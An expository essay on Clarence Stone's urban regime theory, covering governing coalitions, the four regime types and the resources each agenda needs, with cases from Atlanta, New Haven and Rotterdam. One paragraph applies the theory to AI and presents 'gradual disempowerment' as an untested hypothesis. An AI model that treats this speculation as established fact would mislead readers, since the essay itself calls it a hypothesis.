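# Urban regime types and the resources that ambitious governing agendas need

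## What an urban regime is and why winning office is not enough

Urban regime theory seeks to explain who governs cities, how they do it, and why some city governments achieve their aims while others stall. American political scientists developed it in the 1980s, and Smith's 2019 encyclopedia entry, *Urban Regime Theory*, describes it as the dominant approach to US city politics since then. The central figure is Clarence Stone, who spent years studying Atlanta's politics and then tried to generalise from them. In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) sorted city governments into four types by what they attempt, and argued that a governing group lasts only if it can gather resources to match its aims.

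An urban regime, in this literature, is a lasting and largely informal arrangement through which officials and private actors combine resources to govern a city. The term does not imply dictatorship. Resources are anything a partner can contribute, including legal authority, money, land, expertise, organisation and public support. A regime's membership is not set by charter or election. Much of the arrangement rests on tacit understandings, so a researcher who studies only the record of official acts will miss a good part of it, as Stone and Whelan warn in *Through A Glass Darkly*.

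Urban regime theory tries to explain why mayors win elections and then can't carry out what they promised. Atlanta is the standard case. In 1973 its voters chose Maynard Jackson, the city's first black mayor, with help from poorer black residents. Jackson encouraged neighbourhoods to take part in city planning and challenged the downtown business leaders, which made him more popular but hurt his programme. *Clarence N. Stone* (Pierre, 1991), a review of Stone's book on Atlanta, reports his conclusion that Jackson failed largely because the business elite and the white middle class tacitly opposed him. Jackson's voters got stalemate and friction more than better living conditions. The next mayor, Andrew Young, went back to working with the business leaders and openly explained why: "Politics doesn't control the world. Money does."

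An earlier, cruder episode began in September 1966, when disorder broke out in two of Atlanta's black neighbourhoods. That November the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 new homes for people on low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. Builders put up only a few thousand, according to Domhoff's *Atlanta*, which draws on an earlier study by Stone. City officials blamed neighbourhood opposition, but Stone thought the lack of business support mattered more, since business leaders had made it plain that they wanted low-income housing outside the city. The promise failed without anyone having to repeal it. Pierre calls Atlanta a deviant case in most respects, so we can't infer from these two episodes how often such things happen elsewhere, but they make the mechanism easy to see.

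Scholars had been arguing about who runs American cities since 1953, when the sociologist Floyd Hunter published *Community Power Structure*, a study of Atlanta. Hunter had 14 well-informed residents pick the top leaders from lists with 175 names, kept the 40 who got the most votes, and interviewed 27 of them. He concluded that a small set of businessmen settled policy over lunch and in private clubs before the public heard of it. The political scientist Robert Dahl responded in 1961 with *Who Governs?*, a study of New Haven. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, describes how he tried to trace everyone who took part in decisions on party nominations, redevelopment and schools between 1955 and 1959. Dahl found that different people were active in each field, and that the mayor started initiatives and then sold them to business. His view, pluralism, was that money, votes, knowledge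 and social standing are unequally distributed but no group has all of them, so many groups compete and politicians listen to anyone who might swing an election. Critics said that Hunter had measured reputations, and that Dahl's method of watching decisions missed issues that never came up for one. Stone agreed with Dahl that no group commands a whole city, but thought this explained little because it is true nearly everywhere. He also accepted Hunter's point that a few private actors matter far more than their numbers suggest, though he held that they too need the government. For Stone, the useful question was therefore who can get things done in a city, and with whose help.

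### What city hall can't do alone

Stone assumes that voters choose the main officials in open contests and that private owners make most of the decisions about investment. A regime is the set of arrangements that bridges this division between public and private control. The theory therefore explains little about a planned economy or a city without real elections. In this theory, the economy influences policy but does not dictate it. Cities in the 1950s and 1960s had to respond somehow to the decline of manufacturing, but Stone points out that nothing in that decline obliged Baltimore to spend years turning its harbour over to conventions and tourism while neglecting its schools.

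The weakness of public authority on its own follows from the division. A council can zone land, tax it and, through eminent domain, force an owner to sell. It can't order a firm to build or a bank to lend. Stone (2009), in *Who Is Governed?*, adds informal networks of access to jobs and control over migration to the matters that lie beyond a city's reach. He also gives an example that needs no theory at all. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans, the mayor ordered everyone out. Many residents left. Many others had no car and no credit card, there was no coordinated plan to move them, and they stayed. The order was official and clear, but obeying it took things that the order didn't supply. (A government with enough buses could have supplied some of them, so the case shows what authority lacks without resources rather than that the resources must always be private.)

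The claim that public authority alone achieves little is safest for American cities, where Stone developed it. Stone allows that national governments have more authority than local ones and that European authorities have more than American ones, though he thinks that even a strong state needs private cooperation to change how people live and do business. Smith reports that the political scientist Jonathan Davies studied urban partnerships in Britain and found that business played a mainly symbolic role while the public sector firmly controlled the decisions. Davies concluded that these partnerships were not regimes.

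### The coalition that wins and the coalition that governs

The voters and groups that win an election do not necessarily run the city. Stone calls them the electoral coalition and separates them from the governing coalition, the people and organisations whose combined resources let a city carry out its agenda. The two can overlap a good deal. In Atlanta, for most of the period from 1946 to 1988, the governing coalition joined a white business elite, which had plenty of money and few votes, to a black middle class, which had many votes and little money. Mayor Maynard Jackson's poorer supporters belonged to the electoral coalition but never gained much of a place in the governing one, according to Stone because they had little to offer the other major players and were poorly organised.

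Richard Lee, the mayor who rebuilt much of New Haven in Dahl's day, boasted that his allies were the "biggest set of muscles in New Haven". In the passage, which Stone and Whelan reproduce, he attributes their strength to wealth, industry, banks, the leadership of organised labour, intellectual standing, and prestige built up in causes such as the Red Cross. He doesn't mention votes, which he already had and didn't need these allies to provide.

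Businesses have their own reasons to join a regime. Stone argues that a downtown bank has a stake in redevelopment, transport, taxes, policing and schools because its loans, investments and trust holdings depend on the fortunes of the city centre. It may also hold the city's deposits and lend the city money. The bank will therefore be involved in city politics for years, across many issues, whereas pluralists tended to assume that bankers spend their time on banking.

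Pierre points out that if "governing coalition" just means everyone with political power, then everyone with a say is a member by definition and the term explains nothing. The solution is to tie membership to the agenda and count a group as a partner only if the city's main policies would stall without what it contributes. Deciding which groups qualify takes some judgement, but evidence can show that a decision is wrong.

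### "Power to" and "power over"

Most people think of power as the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise have done. Stone calls this "power over". People resist it, and overcoming their resistance takes a lot of resources, so pluralists concluded that nobody in a large society has very much power. Stone also describes "power to", the capacity to get things done by combining resources. A mayor who can take land but has no capital can't rebuild a downtown, and neither can a bank that has capital but can't assemble the land. By working together, they create a capacity to rebuild that neither had before and that no election could have given them.

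New Haven's redevelopment displaced a fifth of the population and met substantial opposition. Dahl attributed its success to Mayor Lee's skill in stirring up latent support and to a policy that spread its benefits widely. Stone instead emphasizes the partnership among a mayor in control of his party and government, skilled staff, businessmen and Yale University, with federal money to bring them together. He argues that redevelopment went ahead because a small number of people could agree on it and had the means to carry it out.

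Probably the most original part of Stone's theory is its claim about motives. Stone thinks that people's wants shift towards what looks feasible, whereas pluralists treated those wants as fixed in advance and politics as a way of adding them up. People like to join causes that might succeed, so an agenda with capable backers attracts more of them, while a worthier one without such backers loses the few supporters it had. Established partners also know and trust each other, which makes them hard to replace and helps regimes last. Young's administration differed a great deal from Jackson's, yet Stone counts both as parts of a single Atlanta regime because its central members and their way of securing cooperation stayed the same.

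"Power to" can sound gentler than it is. By Domhoff's account, expressways, urban renewal and downtown building pushed one in seven of Atlanta's people out of their homes between 1956 and 1966. It hardly mattered to them that the coalition was cooperating rather than commanding, and Stone himself says that "power to" becomes a form of "power over" for those outside the coalition. Domhoff, a long-standing partisan of Hunter's, reads Stone's findings as a complete vindication of Hunter, with a business elite in charge all along. But in his own account, business leaders had to agree to sites for low-income housing to win black leaders' support, and an elite that could simply rule would not have needed to bargain. A white neighbourhood then blocked the sites, which did the business leaders little harm, so being partners in the coalition did not guarantee that black leaders got what had been agreed.

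### Selective incentives

Cooperation of this sort is held together largely by selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to those who take part. If a city plans a convention centre, the builder gets a contract, the law firm gets fees, the bank handles the borrowing, and construction workers get jobs. The mayor gets a visible achievement, and a neighbourhood leader who was going to object may soften their opposition in return for a new playground. If the same city improves its schools, every family gains, including those that did nothing to help, and the people who did help get no extra reward. A coalition for the convention centre therefore forms fairly easily, while one for the schools has to find people who will work for years because they share its purpose.

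Stone thinks this explains a lot about why American cities rebuilt their centres so energetically. Redevelopment gave Lee a visible achievement, gave his party patronage, and gave business and Yale better surroundings. It also produced smaller benefits, such as new schools and housing for the elderly, which softened the opposition. But according to the publisher's summary of *Regime Politics*, Stone's 1989 book on Atlanta, the city's poverty rate after all that building was second only to Newark's, and arrangements made from selective incentives and inside deals "can serve only limited purposes". Stone doesn't regard selective incentives as the only way to hold a coalition together. Suburban parents organise around their schools without being offered contracts, though they start with a good tax base and neighbours who expect their children to do well.

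Much of the money came from Washington, and when federal support shrank in the 1970s and 1980s, the coalitions changed. Stone (2015), in *Now and Then*, dates the end of the redevelopment period to about 1980. Since then, he says, leadership at the top of cities has fragmented and organised business has lost some of its role, while foundations, universities and hospitals have taken on larger ones. Smith complains that scholars have stretched the word "regime" to cover almost any cooperation, including short-lived deals. Even in a city with no regime in the strict sense, the mayor will still need partners.

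### Votes and resources

Stone explains a partner's weight using a definition of politics from the British political theorist Bernard Crick. Crick defines politics as the activity of conciliating different interests by giving them a share of power "in proportion to their importance to the welfare and survival of the whole community". Crick never elaborated on the proportion, but Stone makes it central to his argument. As a description of how power is shared, it is far from one person, one vote. A large group that votes reliably can still have little weight by this measure if the city could carry on without what it contributes.

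Stone concedes that people fight over which contributions are important, and the fight is unfair because some contributions are easier to see than others. When an employer threatens to leave town, everyone can immediately see what the city would lose, but a city tends to learn how much it needs its refuse collectors only when they stop work.

Stone quotes a 1966 essay by the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan on his own country: "Votes count but resources decide." Elections still mattered in Atlanta. The black middle class brought votes to the city's coalition, and Young used his office to win black residents a share of the money. Pierre reports that Stone sees the influence of business in Atlanta as a violation of the democratic rule of one person, one vote, and that Stone's book ends by calling that rule "not enough".

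Crick's proportion matters for AI because it ties influence to being needed, although none of these writers was discussing AI. Officials and investors have had to bargain with people who own little partly because they needed those people's labour, skills and ability to organise. If AI systems came to supply much of this, people could keep their votes but lose much of their bargaining power. Some AI researchers call a step-by-step loss of this kind gradual disempowerment. It is a hypothesis, and testing it against Stone's theory first requires identifying the resources each kind of agenda needs.

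## Classifying a governing agenda: the four regime types

Listing the resources an agenda needs requires first deciding what kind of agenda it is. Stone classifies agendas by their governing task, meaning the work they demand. His four types, from the easiest task to the hardest, are maintaining services, promoting development, pursuing middle-class progressive goals, and expanding opportunity for the lower class. These names describe aims, but two cities with the same aim can face quite different work.

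### Maintenance regimes

A maintenance regime makes no effort to introduce significant change. City hall only delivers routine services and leaves social and economic life as it is. Officials need little from bankers or employers. They periodically need voters' approval at the ballot box, which many voters give because they want low taxes. Scepticism and indifference do no harm, since the regime doesn't depend on enthusiasm.

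Although this arrangement demands little, Stone says it has become less common because its rewards are also small. Private backers have to be content with the city as it is, even if it is in decline. Officials give up the chance to have a wider impact and become well known. Stone thinks the type appeals mostly to "provincials" who are happy to work in a small arena among friends and neighbours. This explanation relies heavily on ambition, so it probably fits the mayors of large cities better than the part-time councillors of small towns.

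Maintenance is also easy only while a city's circumstances stay the same. Van Ostaaijen (2024), in *Using the Urban Regime Framework to Study Processes of Urban Governance*, describes two Dutch regions, the Achterhoek and the Hoeksche Waard, that expected to lose population. Local people there wanted to keep their schools, shops and sports facilities. This modest aim resembled maintenance, but the task was no longer routine because local governments, businesses and civic groups had to form a coalition to merge some schools and decide which places would get new housing.

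### Development regimes

A development regime tries to change land use to promote growth or counter decline. Stone's example is Mayor Lee's coalition in New Haven. The governing task is to coordinate institutional elites, meaning the people who run the city's government, banks, large firms and similar bodies.

Private investors will commit money only if they believe an area is going to improve, and they often want city hall to act first. So the city buys and clears land, builds public facilities or offers some other subsidy, and the investors follow. The participants all have to act together, but there are few of them, so they can agree on a plan without great difficulty. City hall doesn't have to spread inducements widely and rarely has to force anyone.

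A development regime needs almost nothing from ordinary residents except that they not vote the mayor out. Stone observes that development goes most smoothly when the public is passive, and that officials often shield development from popular control. Smith reports that the political scientist Paul Peterson, in his 1981 book *City Limits*, advised cities to set up development authorities that could pursue growth without the usual approvals or public votes. But in Kalamazoo, small property owners worried about their taxes used a referendum to veto the city's redevelopment programme.

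Developers, lawyers, bankers and building workers all benefit from development through the selective incentives described in the previous section. The mayor gets a quick and visible achievement but also runs a risk, because these projects displace people and cause conflict. Stone points out that the immediate harm usually falls on particular neighbourhoods. Mayors also tend to associate themselves with the announcement of a plan more than with the details of carrying it out, but this doesn't always protect them. Kevin White's development projects made him unpopular as mayor of Boston.

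### Middle-class progressive regimes

Progressive regimes pursue environmental protection, historic preservation, affordable housing, good design, affirmative action, and linkage funds, which are payments that a city requires from developers and spends on social purposes. Some of these goals depend on the development that the city is restricting, since it can't collect linkage funds from developers who don't build. A progressive government therefore has to encourage development or at least not prevent it.

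Stone calls the governing task a complex form of regulation. Officials watch what investors and large institutions do, and adjust inducements and penalties until the city gets a suitable mix of activity and restriction. If they ask too much of a developer, it builds in another town, and if they ask too little, the city has no money to spend on housing. Business takes part less willingly than in a development regime, but it still has a choice because firms can invest elsewhere.

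Stone grants that a city's attractiveness to investors affects how far it can go with a progressive programme, but he argues that progressive cities aren't simply the ones so attractive that investors will accept almost any restriction. Even declining cities often have areas that investors want, which gives officials something to bargain with, and many cities that investors like very much impose few restrictions. The second reason is stronger, because the first shows only that a poor city can strike some bargains, not that it could sustain a progressive programme. Stone adds that the investors need not be businesses. New York's long-running progressive housing policy relied partly on money from labour unions, although such investors may be inexperienced and harder to work with.

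The public plays a larger part in a progressive regime than in a development regime. Regulation needs an attentive electorate that will back officials when a developer objects, though it doesn't need mass mobilization. Progressive policies also involve trade-offs, such as fewer new buildings in return for better ones. Stone therefore values seats for citizens on oversight boards and commissions, where they learn how complicated the choices are and stay committed to the goals. He says the difficult part is choosing goals that are both feasible and socially significant.

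Stone calls these regimes middle-class because they depend on volunteers who can read a planning document or run a meeting. These volunteers work through civic organisations, which fill the gap left by weak local parties in American cities, where local government has an unusual amount of responsibility for planning. Most progressive communities in the United States therefore have large middle-class populations, and Stone notes that the middle class was also crucial to progressive government in Paris.

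He says much less about rewards for progressive regimes than for development regimes. The benefits of a progressive regime, such as cleaner air or a preserved street, rarely work as selective incentives. So a politician will find the agenda attractive where active voters already want it, and risky where voters pay little attention or investors are scarce.

### Lower-class opportunity expansion regimes

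Stone's most demanding type would offer poorer residents better education and job training, better transport, and more chances to own a home or a business. Its governing task is mass mobilisation. He says such regimes are largely hypothetical in the United States, though he finds hints of them in some community organisations. He also thinks Chicago moved in this direction at times under Mayor Harold Washington.

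Such a regime would face all the difficulties of a progressive one. Employers and lenders would have to change their practices without leaving the city. That requires regulation, which lasts only if an organised constituency monitors it. A lower-class constituency starts with fewer organisational resources than a middle-class one, so someone has to help it build them.

The regime would also have to change what people expect. Stone argues that people who have always had restricted opportunities become skilled at coping with disappointment and have good reason for their low expectations. He dislikes the phrase "culture of poverty" because it partly blames the victim, and because the conditions that produce low expectations are mostly still there. Changing these expectations takes real opportunities, meaning decent jobs for those who complete the training, rather than pep talks about hard work.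 Stone gives the example of school compacts, which guarantee high school graduates a job or financial support for college. Young people then have to believe in the offer, which takes encouragement from their families and friends as well as from officials.

The hardest part is getting employers and colleges to offer places at the same time as people prepare for them. If the institutions offer only a few places, expectations stay low and few people prepare. If they offer many and few people use them, the institutions withdraw or turn to something else. Each side therefore has good reason to wait for the other, and a small pilot scheme can't break this deadlock because a few scattered openings don't change what a whole neighbourhood expects. Stone accepts that a city could build up its programme in stages, but he thinks it would have to be large and fast enough to sustain a change of outlook.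 It would probably also need money from outside the city.

An officeholder has little personal reason to begin a long campaign that would bring few quick returns. American local politics depends largely on the personal organisations of politicians who need results they can take credit for. A politician who took on such a campaign would need unusual patience or partners who would still be there after the next election.

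Stone writes "opportunity expansion" rather than "redistribution" because redistribution suggests a zero-sum transfer, in which poorer residents gain only what others lose. He wants to treat the lower class as more than claimants for services, and argues that everyone may gain when the workforce becomes more skilled and more people own property. Here he disagrees with Peterson, who held that cities should concentrate on economic growth because it benefits all residents, while social policy benefits particular groups. If Stone is right, a job-training programme can also benefit the whole city. But his wording makes the bargain sound easier than it is. Taxpayers and employers would bear the costs at the start, while the gains come later and are uncertain, so the programme would feel like redistribution to them.

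### Reading the agenda from what a city does

To classify a real city, a researcher needs to know what its government has pursued over several years. Campaigns and speeches are poor guides, particularly as mayors like to announce projects and then keep their distance from them. Urban Affairs Review's *Analyzing Urban Politics* (2019) describes how activist groups organised for years before Jim Kenney won Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral election. Within weeks of taking office, he was reaching out to downtown business leaders and giving a major speech to the chamber of commerce. A researcher might have guessed from the campaign that his agenda was progressive, or from the speech that it was development. The speech is good evidence of whose cooperation Kenney thought he needed, but only later budgets and projects could show what he did with it.

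The word "progressive" is ambiguous. Clavel and Goldsmith (2014) note that local activists and officials have used it for citizen participation, the inclusion of marginalised groups and a concern with justice. A mayor who uses it may therefore mean stricter rules for developers, the goal of Stone's progressive type, or better prospects for the poor, the goal of his opportunity type and a much harder task.

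Agendas can also change without an announcement. The two Dutch regions with shrinking populations both began around 2010 with broad plans covering housing, schools, health care and the economy, and both ended up concentrating on the economy. In the Achterhoek the partners said so openly and set out to attract "Smart Industry", while in the Hoeksche Waard economic projects gradually crowded out the rest. Official statements would have revealed only the Achterhoek's change, so researchers also have to interview people and track how money is spent.

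Van Ostaaijen proposes organising the evidence into four building blocks from Stone's later work: the agenda, the governing coalition, the coalition's resources and the scheme of cooperation. The agenda is the set of problems that policymakers prioritise. The scheme of cooperation is the way coalition members deal with one another, which in Atlanta meant negotiation behind the scenes. A researcher using this method divides the city's history into periods, describes each block separately for each period, and only then checks whether the coalition's resources matched its agenda.

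His fullest example is Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city. In 2002 a new anti-establishment party, Livable Rotterdam, won 34.7 per cent of the vote after a bitter campaign about safety and immigration. Three established parties had said they wouldn't negotiate with it, but two of them joined it in government. The table, following van Ostaaijen, sets out the four blocks before and after the election, with the main questions for each.

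| Building block | Questions | 1998–2002 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | What comes first? Were there rivals? | Safety had some attention but was not the main priority | Safety came first |
| Governing coalition | Who is behind the agenda, and what attracted them? | The dominant parties treated safety as secondary, and its main backers were outside the coalition | Livable Rotterdam, the mayor and aldermen, the police and the district attorney |
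| Resources | What can members use? Does the need change? | Safety's backers lacked money and an electoral mandate | An electoral mandate, city money, and the powers of police and prosecutors |
| Scheme of cooperation | How do members deal with one another? | Formal and informal negotiation | Formal and informal negotiation, including private meetings between former opponents |

The evidence for the new agenda is mostly financial. More than half of the city's budget for new priorities went to safety, and the council reallocated 100 million euros between 2002 and 2006. The agenda also outlived its best-known advocate, party leader Pim Fortuyn, who was murdered in May 2002. The coalition largely held together until the 2006 election.

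Stone has no type for a law-and-order agenda. Rotterdam's programme looks like maintenance by subject, because policing is a routine service. But its task was closer to development, since a handful of institutions had to agree on a change of direction and act together. Unlike many development agendas, it wasn't insulated from voters, because the election gave the coalition its mandate. Since Stone's ranking depends on the task, researchers should classify agendas by task and say when the fit is loose.

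Van Ostaaijen's case of the Arnhem–Nijmegen region shows why an agenda's subject can mislead. The region's municipalities and regional government agreed to build 26,000 homes between 2005 and 2010. After the financial crisis, the regional board decided that the area needed fewer new homes and asked municipalities to cut their plans. The subject was still housing and the partners were much the same, but the board now had to hold back municipalities that wanted to build, which is closer to regulation than to coordination. Many resisted. The change of task can't fully explain this, because around 2010 the national government also took away some of the regional board's money and powers.

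The four blocks are harder to keep apart than they look. Van Ostaaijen admits that describing who is in a coalition comes close to describing how its members cooperate. He also found that one of the Dutch studies discussed a provincial government under "agenda" and "resources" but left it out of the coalition, although it was among the biggest funders. For classification, it matters most to keep the agenda separate from the coalition. A researcher who infers a development agenda from the presence of bankers in the coalition can't then use the bankers to explain that agenda.

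### Mixed cases

Because cities usually pursue several goals at once, it is best to classify each policy by its task before labeling the city. New York's union-financed housing can count as progressive policy without making New York a progressive regime. Some measures need to be split because they involve more than one kind of task. If a city charges developers a linkage fee and spends the money on job training for poor residents, collecting the fee is a regulatory task, while getting residents into training and then into jobs is an opportunity-expansion task. The city might do the first well and the second badly, which a single label would hide.

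The next step is to find the policy that holds the coalition together. Stone argues that when a coalition can't deliver on its central agenda, its members disengage and others may replace them. One test of a policy is therefore whether the city's important partners would leave if the city dropped it. Mayor Lee's business partners in New Haven would hardly have left if he had dropped the new schools, which Stone counts among the "small opportunities" that came with redevelopment, so New Haven was a development regime even though it built schools. If no policy passes the test, the city may have several programmes but no regime.

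### Mislabelled cities

One common mistake with these labels is to treat a change of policy as a change of regime. Van Ostaaijen cites a 1997 study in which Sites described regime change under three consecutive New York mayors. The political scientists Karen Mossberger and Gerry Stoker objected that Sites had mistaken temporary shifts of strategy for a change of regime. If the emphasis of policy changes but the partners, their resources and their ways of dealing with each other stay the same, the regime hasn't changed. Stone applied this reasoning when he counted the Jackson and Young administrations in Atlanta as parts of one regime.

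Scholars disagree about how long an arrangement must last to count as a regime. Van Ostaaijen found that some require several decades, while others accept a single council term of four or six years. Two researchers declined to use the word "regime" for partnerships that had mostly lasted 20 to 50 years. Stone cares less about duration than about whether a coalition can set a city's priorities.

The other mistake is to see a partnership where leaders only want one. Some earlier studies described public and private leaders as working together in Detroit under its longtime mayor, Coleman Young. *Urban regimes and leadership in Detroit* (1994) concluded instead that the two sides had only partly solved their problems of cooperation and that no effective partnership had emerged. Examining the scheme of cooperation can reveal this kind of error. A city can have a development agenda on paper, and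 a mayor and business leaders who want growth, but still lack the working relationship that would make it a development regime.

Bristol, in England, is harder to judge. Alan DiGaetano and John Klemanski called its government a regime in 1993 even though business took no part and the partners had no strong consensus. Mossberger and Stoker count business participation as essential, so by their definition the label is wrong. In his later work, Stone held that no particular group, including business, has to be a member, and that membership depends on the problem. On his view the absence of business doesn't disqualify Bristol, but the lack of consensus is still a difficulty, since members of a regime have to agree on enough to act together. Mossberger and Stoker warn in *The evolution of urban regime theory* that applying the word too generously risks making it meaningless.

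### Other ways of sorting

Van Ostaaijen counts at least thirty variations on the urban regime that scholars have proposed since the turn of the century. Three of the rival schemes are useful because they address different questions from Stone's.

Stoker and Mossberger's *Urban Regime Theory in Comparative Perspective* (1994) sorts regimes by the partners' motives, to compare cities in different countries. In an organic regime, the partners share a settled local life and want to preserve it. In an instrumental regime, they want concrete results, such as a finished project and its contracts. In a symbolic regime, they want to change how residents and outsiders see the city. Laura Misener and Daniel Mason (2008) applied the scheme to Edmonton, Manchester and Melbourne, which were all pursuing growth through major sporting events. They concluded that all three were best described as symbolic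 regimes, with Edmonton a more progressive version. Under Stone's types, all three would probably be development regimes. Sorting by motive better explains why partners joined and what would keep them in, while Stone's types are better for judging how hard an agenda is to carry out.

In *Power and city governance*, DiGaetano and Klemanski (1999) sort regimes by who leads and for what purpose. They drew on more than 200 interviews with local leaders to compare Boston and Detroit with Birmingham and Bristol in England, and traced how pro-growth, growth-management and social-reform groupings arose in these cities. The three names overlap with Stone's development, progressive and opportunity types, but DiGaetano and Klemanski start from the alliance in power and ask how the economy, the population and the structure of the state limit its choices. Their scheme is better than Stone's for explaining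 why cities in different countries ended up with different leaders and aims.

*Six Urban Regime Types* (Clark, 2001) classifies regimes by the parts that government and the market play in achieving efficiency and equity. It also takes account of state laws, such as those that require subsidized businesses to sign contracts setting out their obligations, or that let citizens vote on development projects. The classification covers only economic development policy, so it doesn't help with schools or policing. Within economic development, the six types are the most useful for someone who wants to know how much a city leaves to the market, whether it aims at growth or fairness, and how state law affects those choices.

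Another way to sort regimes is by what the partners trade with each other, which requires first knowing who holds which resources. Stone's types are the best of these schemes for a mayor or voter who wants to know whether a programme can be carried out, because he designed them to connect an agenda with what it requires.

### The limits of the four types

Stone says that the four types are simplifications, even for American cities, and that he didn't design them to capture the complexity of real cases. He uses them to make his argument about matching resources to agendas concrete. A city that fits none of them neatly is therefore not evidence against that argument.

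Stone designed the four types for the United States. He says that differences in central government, national policy and party systems make it very complicated to compare cities in different countries. The Dutch cases support this. Dutch municipalities get most of their income from the national government and depend much less on local business, and government bodies dominated all the coalitions that van Ostaaijen studied. A house-building programme near Arnhem and one in Atlanta could both count as development but need quite different partners.

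Stone's opportunity type is partly hypothetical. American researchers have documented the other three types well, but he described this one by extrapolating from a few communities. He bases his claims about its difficulty mostly on reasoning about the task, not on completed cases. The reasoning is persuasive, particularly about employers and residents who each wait for the other to act. But the scarcity of such regimes is only weak evidence that they are hard to sustain, because few cities may have seriously tried.

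City leadership has fragmented since about 1980, which further limits the classification. Stone (2015), in *Reflections on Regime Politics*, sees little reason to expect a stable and cohesive coalition in today's cities, and Smith reports that Stone now finds agendas less sharply defined. The four types still work for individual policies, since a stadium and a job-training scheme make the same demands as before, whether or not a lasting coalition supports them. In a present-day city, a researcher will often be able to classify only individual policies, not a whole governing agenda.

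## Listing the resources that each agenda needs

After classifying an agenda or a single policy, a researcher identifies the resources needed to carry it out. Under Stone's matching condition, a governing coalition is viable only if it can "mobilize resources commensurate with its main policy agenda". When Desage and Mercure-Jolette interviewed him for *De quoi les villes sont-elles « capables » ?* (2020), he called this almost an "iron law". In *Reflections on Regime Politics* (2015), he stopped expecting today's cities to have stable governing coalitions but still named the need for commensurate resources as a lesson to retain.

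### The matching condition

Stone derives the condition from partners' tendency to leave a coalition that can't deliver what they joined it for. Early successes keep partners in and may attract others with similar aims. The condition therefore applies to the main agenda and not to every project. Mayor Lee's coalition in New Haven would probably not have survived a failure to rebuild the downtown.

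Adequate resources are necessary for success but don't guarantee it. *Using the Urban Regime Framework to Learn from Urban Challenges*, in Urban Affairs Review, gives the example of a city that fails to reform its schools, and lists competing priorities and weak coalition-building as possible causes alongside a shortage of resources. So a programme's failure doesn't by itself show that it was short of resources.

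The reasoning can also become circular. Because "commensurate" has no unit, a researcher might call a coalition's resources sufficient if its programme succeeded and insufficient if it failed. The condition would then hold for every city and explain nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to list what a task requires before they look at how it turned out.

Stone drew the condition as a figure that plots the level of resources against the difficulty of the governing task. A coalition is viable where the two match. The table gives the same information, and its last column adds the resources he names in his text.

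| Type of regime | Governing task | Level of resources | What this type adds to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Routine service delivery | Low | Occasional approval at the ballot box |
| Development | Coordination of institutional elites | Low intermediate | Legal authority, private investment, development expertise, links within business, public subsidy |
| Middle-class progressive | Complex regulation | High intermediate | Organisational capacity to inform, mobilise and involve citizens |
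| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Mass mobilisation | High | Capacity for mass involvement, and probably money or other support from outside the city |

### What each type of agenda requires

The five resources for development serve different purposes. Legal authority, mainly eminent domain, lets the city assemble a large site from many small plots. Private investment pays for most of the building. Development expertise turns a plan into drawings, budgets and contracts. Relationships within business let bankers, developers and lawyers make deals with people they already know. Public subsidy covers costs that would otherwise deter investors.

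The list doesn't include a passive public, one that lets the project go ahead, because a partner can't contribute it. But a coalition that has all five resources can still fail without a passive public, which Kalamazoo's redevelopers lacked.

A progressive agenda needs the same five resources because it depends on the development that it restricts. It also needs organisations that can explain a planning dispute to residents and get them to a hearing. An opportunity agenda needs all of these plus mass involvement, by which Stone means that large numbers of poorer residents must both support the programmes politically and use them. Other agendas require residents to vote, keep watch or stay out of the way, but this one also requires them to finish a course, apply for a job or take on a mortgage themselves.

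Stone presents these lists as cumulative, which fits whole agendas better than individual policies. For example, a city can protect a historic street by refusing demolition permits, which takes legal authority and public backing but hardly any private investment. Stone drew up the basic list for land use, so researchers studying other subjects have to adapt it.

A school compact, which promises pupils jobs or college money, needs different resources from a redevelopment project. Someone with authority over the schools has to agree to it, but nobody has to seize land. It needs jobs from employers instead of capital from investors, and expertise in training instead of construction. Links within business still help, since employers can recruit one another to the scheme, and public subsidy might pay for some of the college places. Organisations that families know have to tell them about the offer,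 and enough pupils have to take it up. A resource belongs on the list only if some part of the programme would stop without it.

### More resources, scarcer resources and broader coalitions

People often summarise Stone by saying that ambitious agendas need "more", which combines three claims: that such agendas need a greater quantity of resources, that they need kinds that are harder to obtain, and that they need broader coalitions. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

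Quantity is the least clear of the three, because money, legal powers and volunteers' evenings have no common unit. Money alone would give the wrong ranking, because Stone ranks development as easier than progressive reform, even though rebuilding the centre of New Haven must have cost far more than a typical progressive measure, such as stricter rules on building design. His "level of resources" makes most sense as the number of different kinds of resource that a coalition has to bring together at once. On this reading, each step needs more by construction, since Stone builds each list by adding to the previous one. A city's record could still show that a task doesn't need something on its list.

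The claim about scarcity is more substantive, but how scarce a resource is depends on the place and the period. Parents who can run a committee are easy to find in a prosperous suburb, which is partly why education comes first there, and much harder to find in a poor neighbourhood where people work irregular hours. Scarcity also depends on national policy. Federal renewal money helped to bring New Haven's partners together, and Stone observes that no similar inducement existed for other possible coalitions. If Washington had paid for community organising on the same scale as land clearance, the resources for an opportunity agenda would have been less scarce, and the gap between the two agendas smaller.

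Whether development needs broader support than maintenance depends on whom we count. If we count only active partners, development needs slightly broader support, because maintenance needs hardly any partners. If we count everyone whose goodwill the agenda requires, development needs narrower support, because it works best with a few elites and a passive public, while maintenance needs most voters' approval from time to time. Either way, the public's role grows only in the agendas after development.

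How broad a coalition needs to be depends on who holds the resources its agenda requires. A few institutions control most of the legal authority and capital in a city, so a handful of people can commit them in one meeting. Attention, trust and willingness to enrol on a course belong to thousands of people. A coalition has to be broad when it needs widely held resources, but including groups whose contributions the agenda doesn't use adds no governing capacity. Stone sees another disadvantage in a narrow coalition: its members' limited experience guides policy, and people outside may struggle to get in. That is a good reason to include more people, but it affects how well a city chooses its goals, not whether it can carry them out.

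Confusing the claims leads to practical mistakes. A mayor who thinks that an ambitious programme needs a broad coalition above all may collect endorsements for a job-training scheme from churches, unions and neighbourhood groups without getting any employer to promise the jobs that trainees need.

### Why the harder agendas cost more

The first reason is that partners become less willing. The banker and the mayor both want the new building, but firms accept a progressive city's rules reluctantly. Stone says coercion works most readily when an active constituency supports it and checks that firms comply. A city whose business partners are reluctant therefore needs that constituency as an additional partner.

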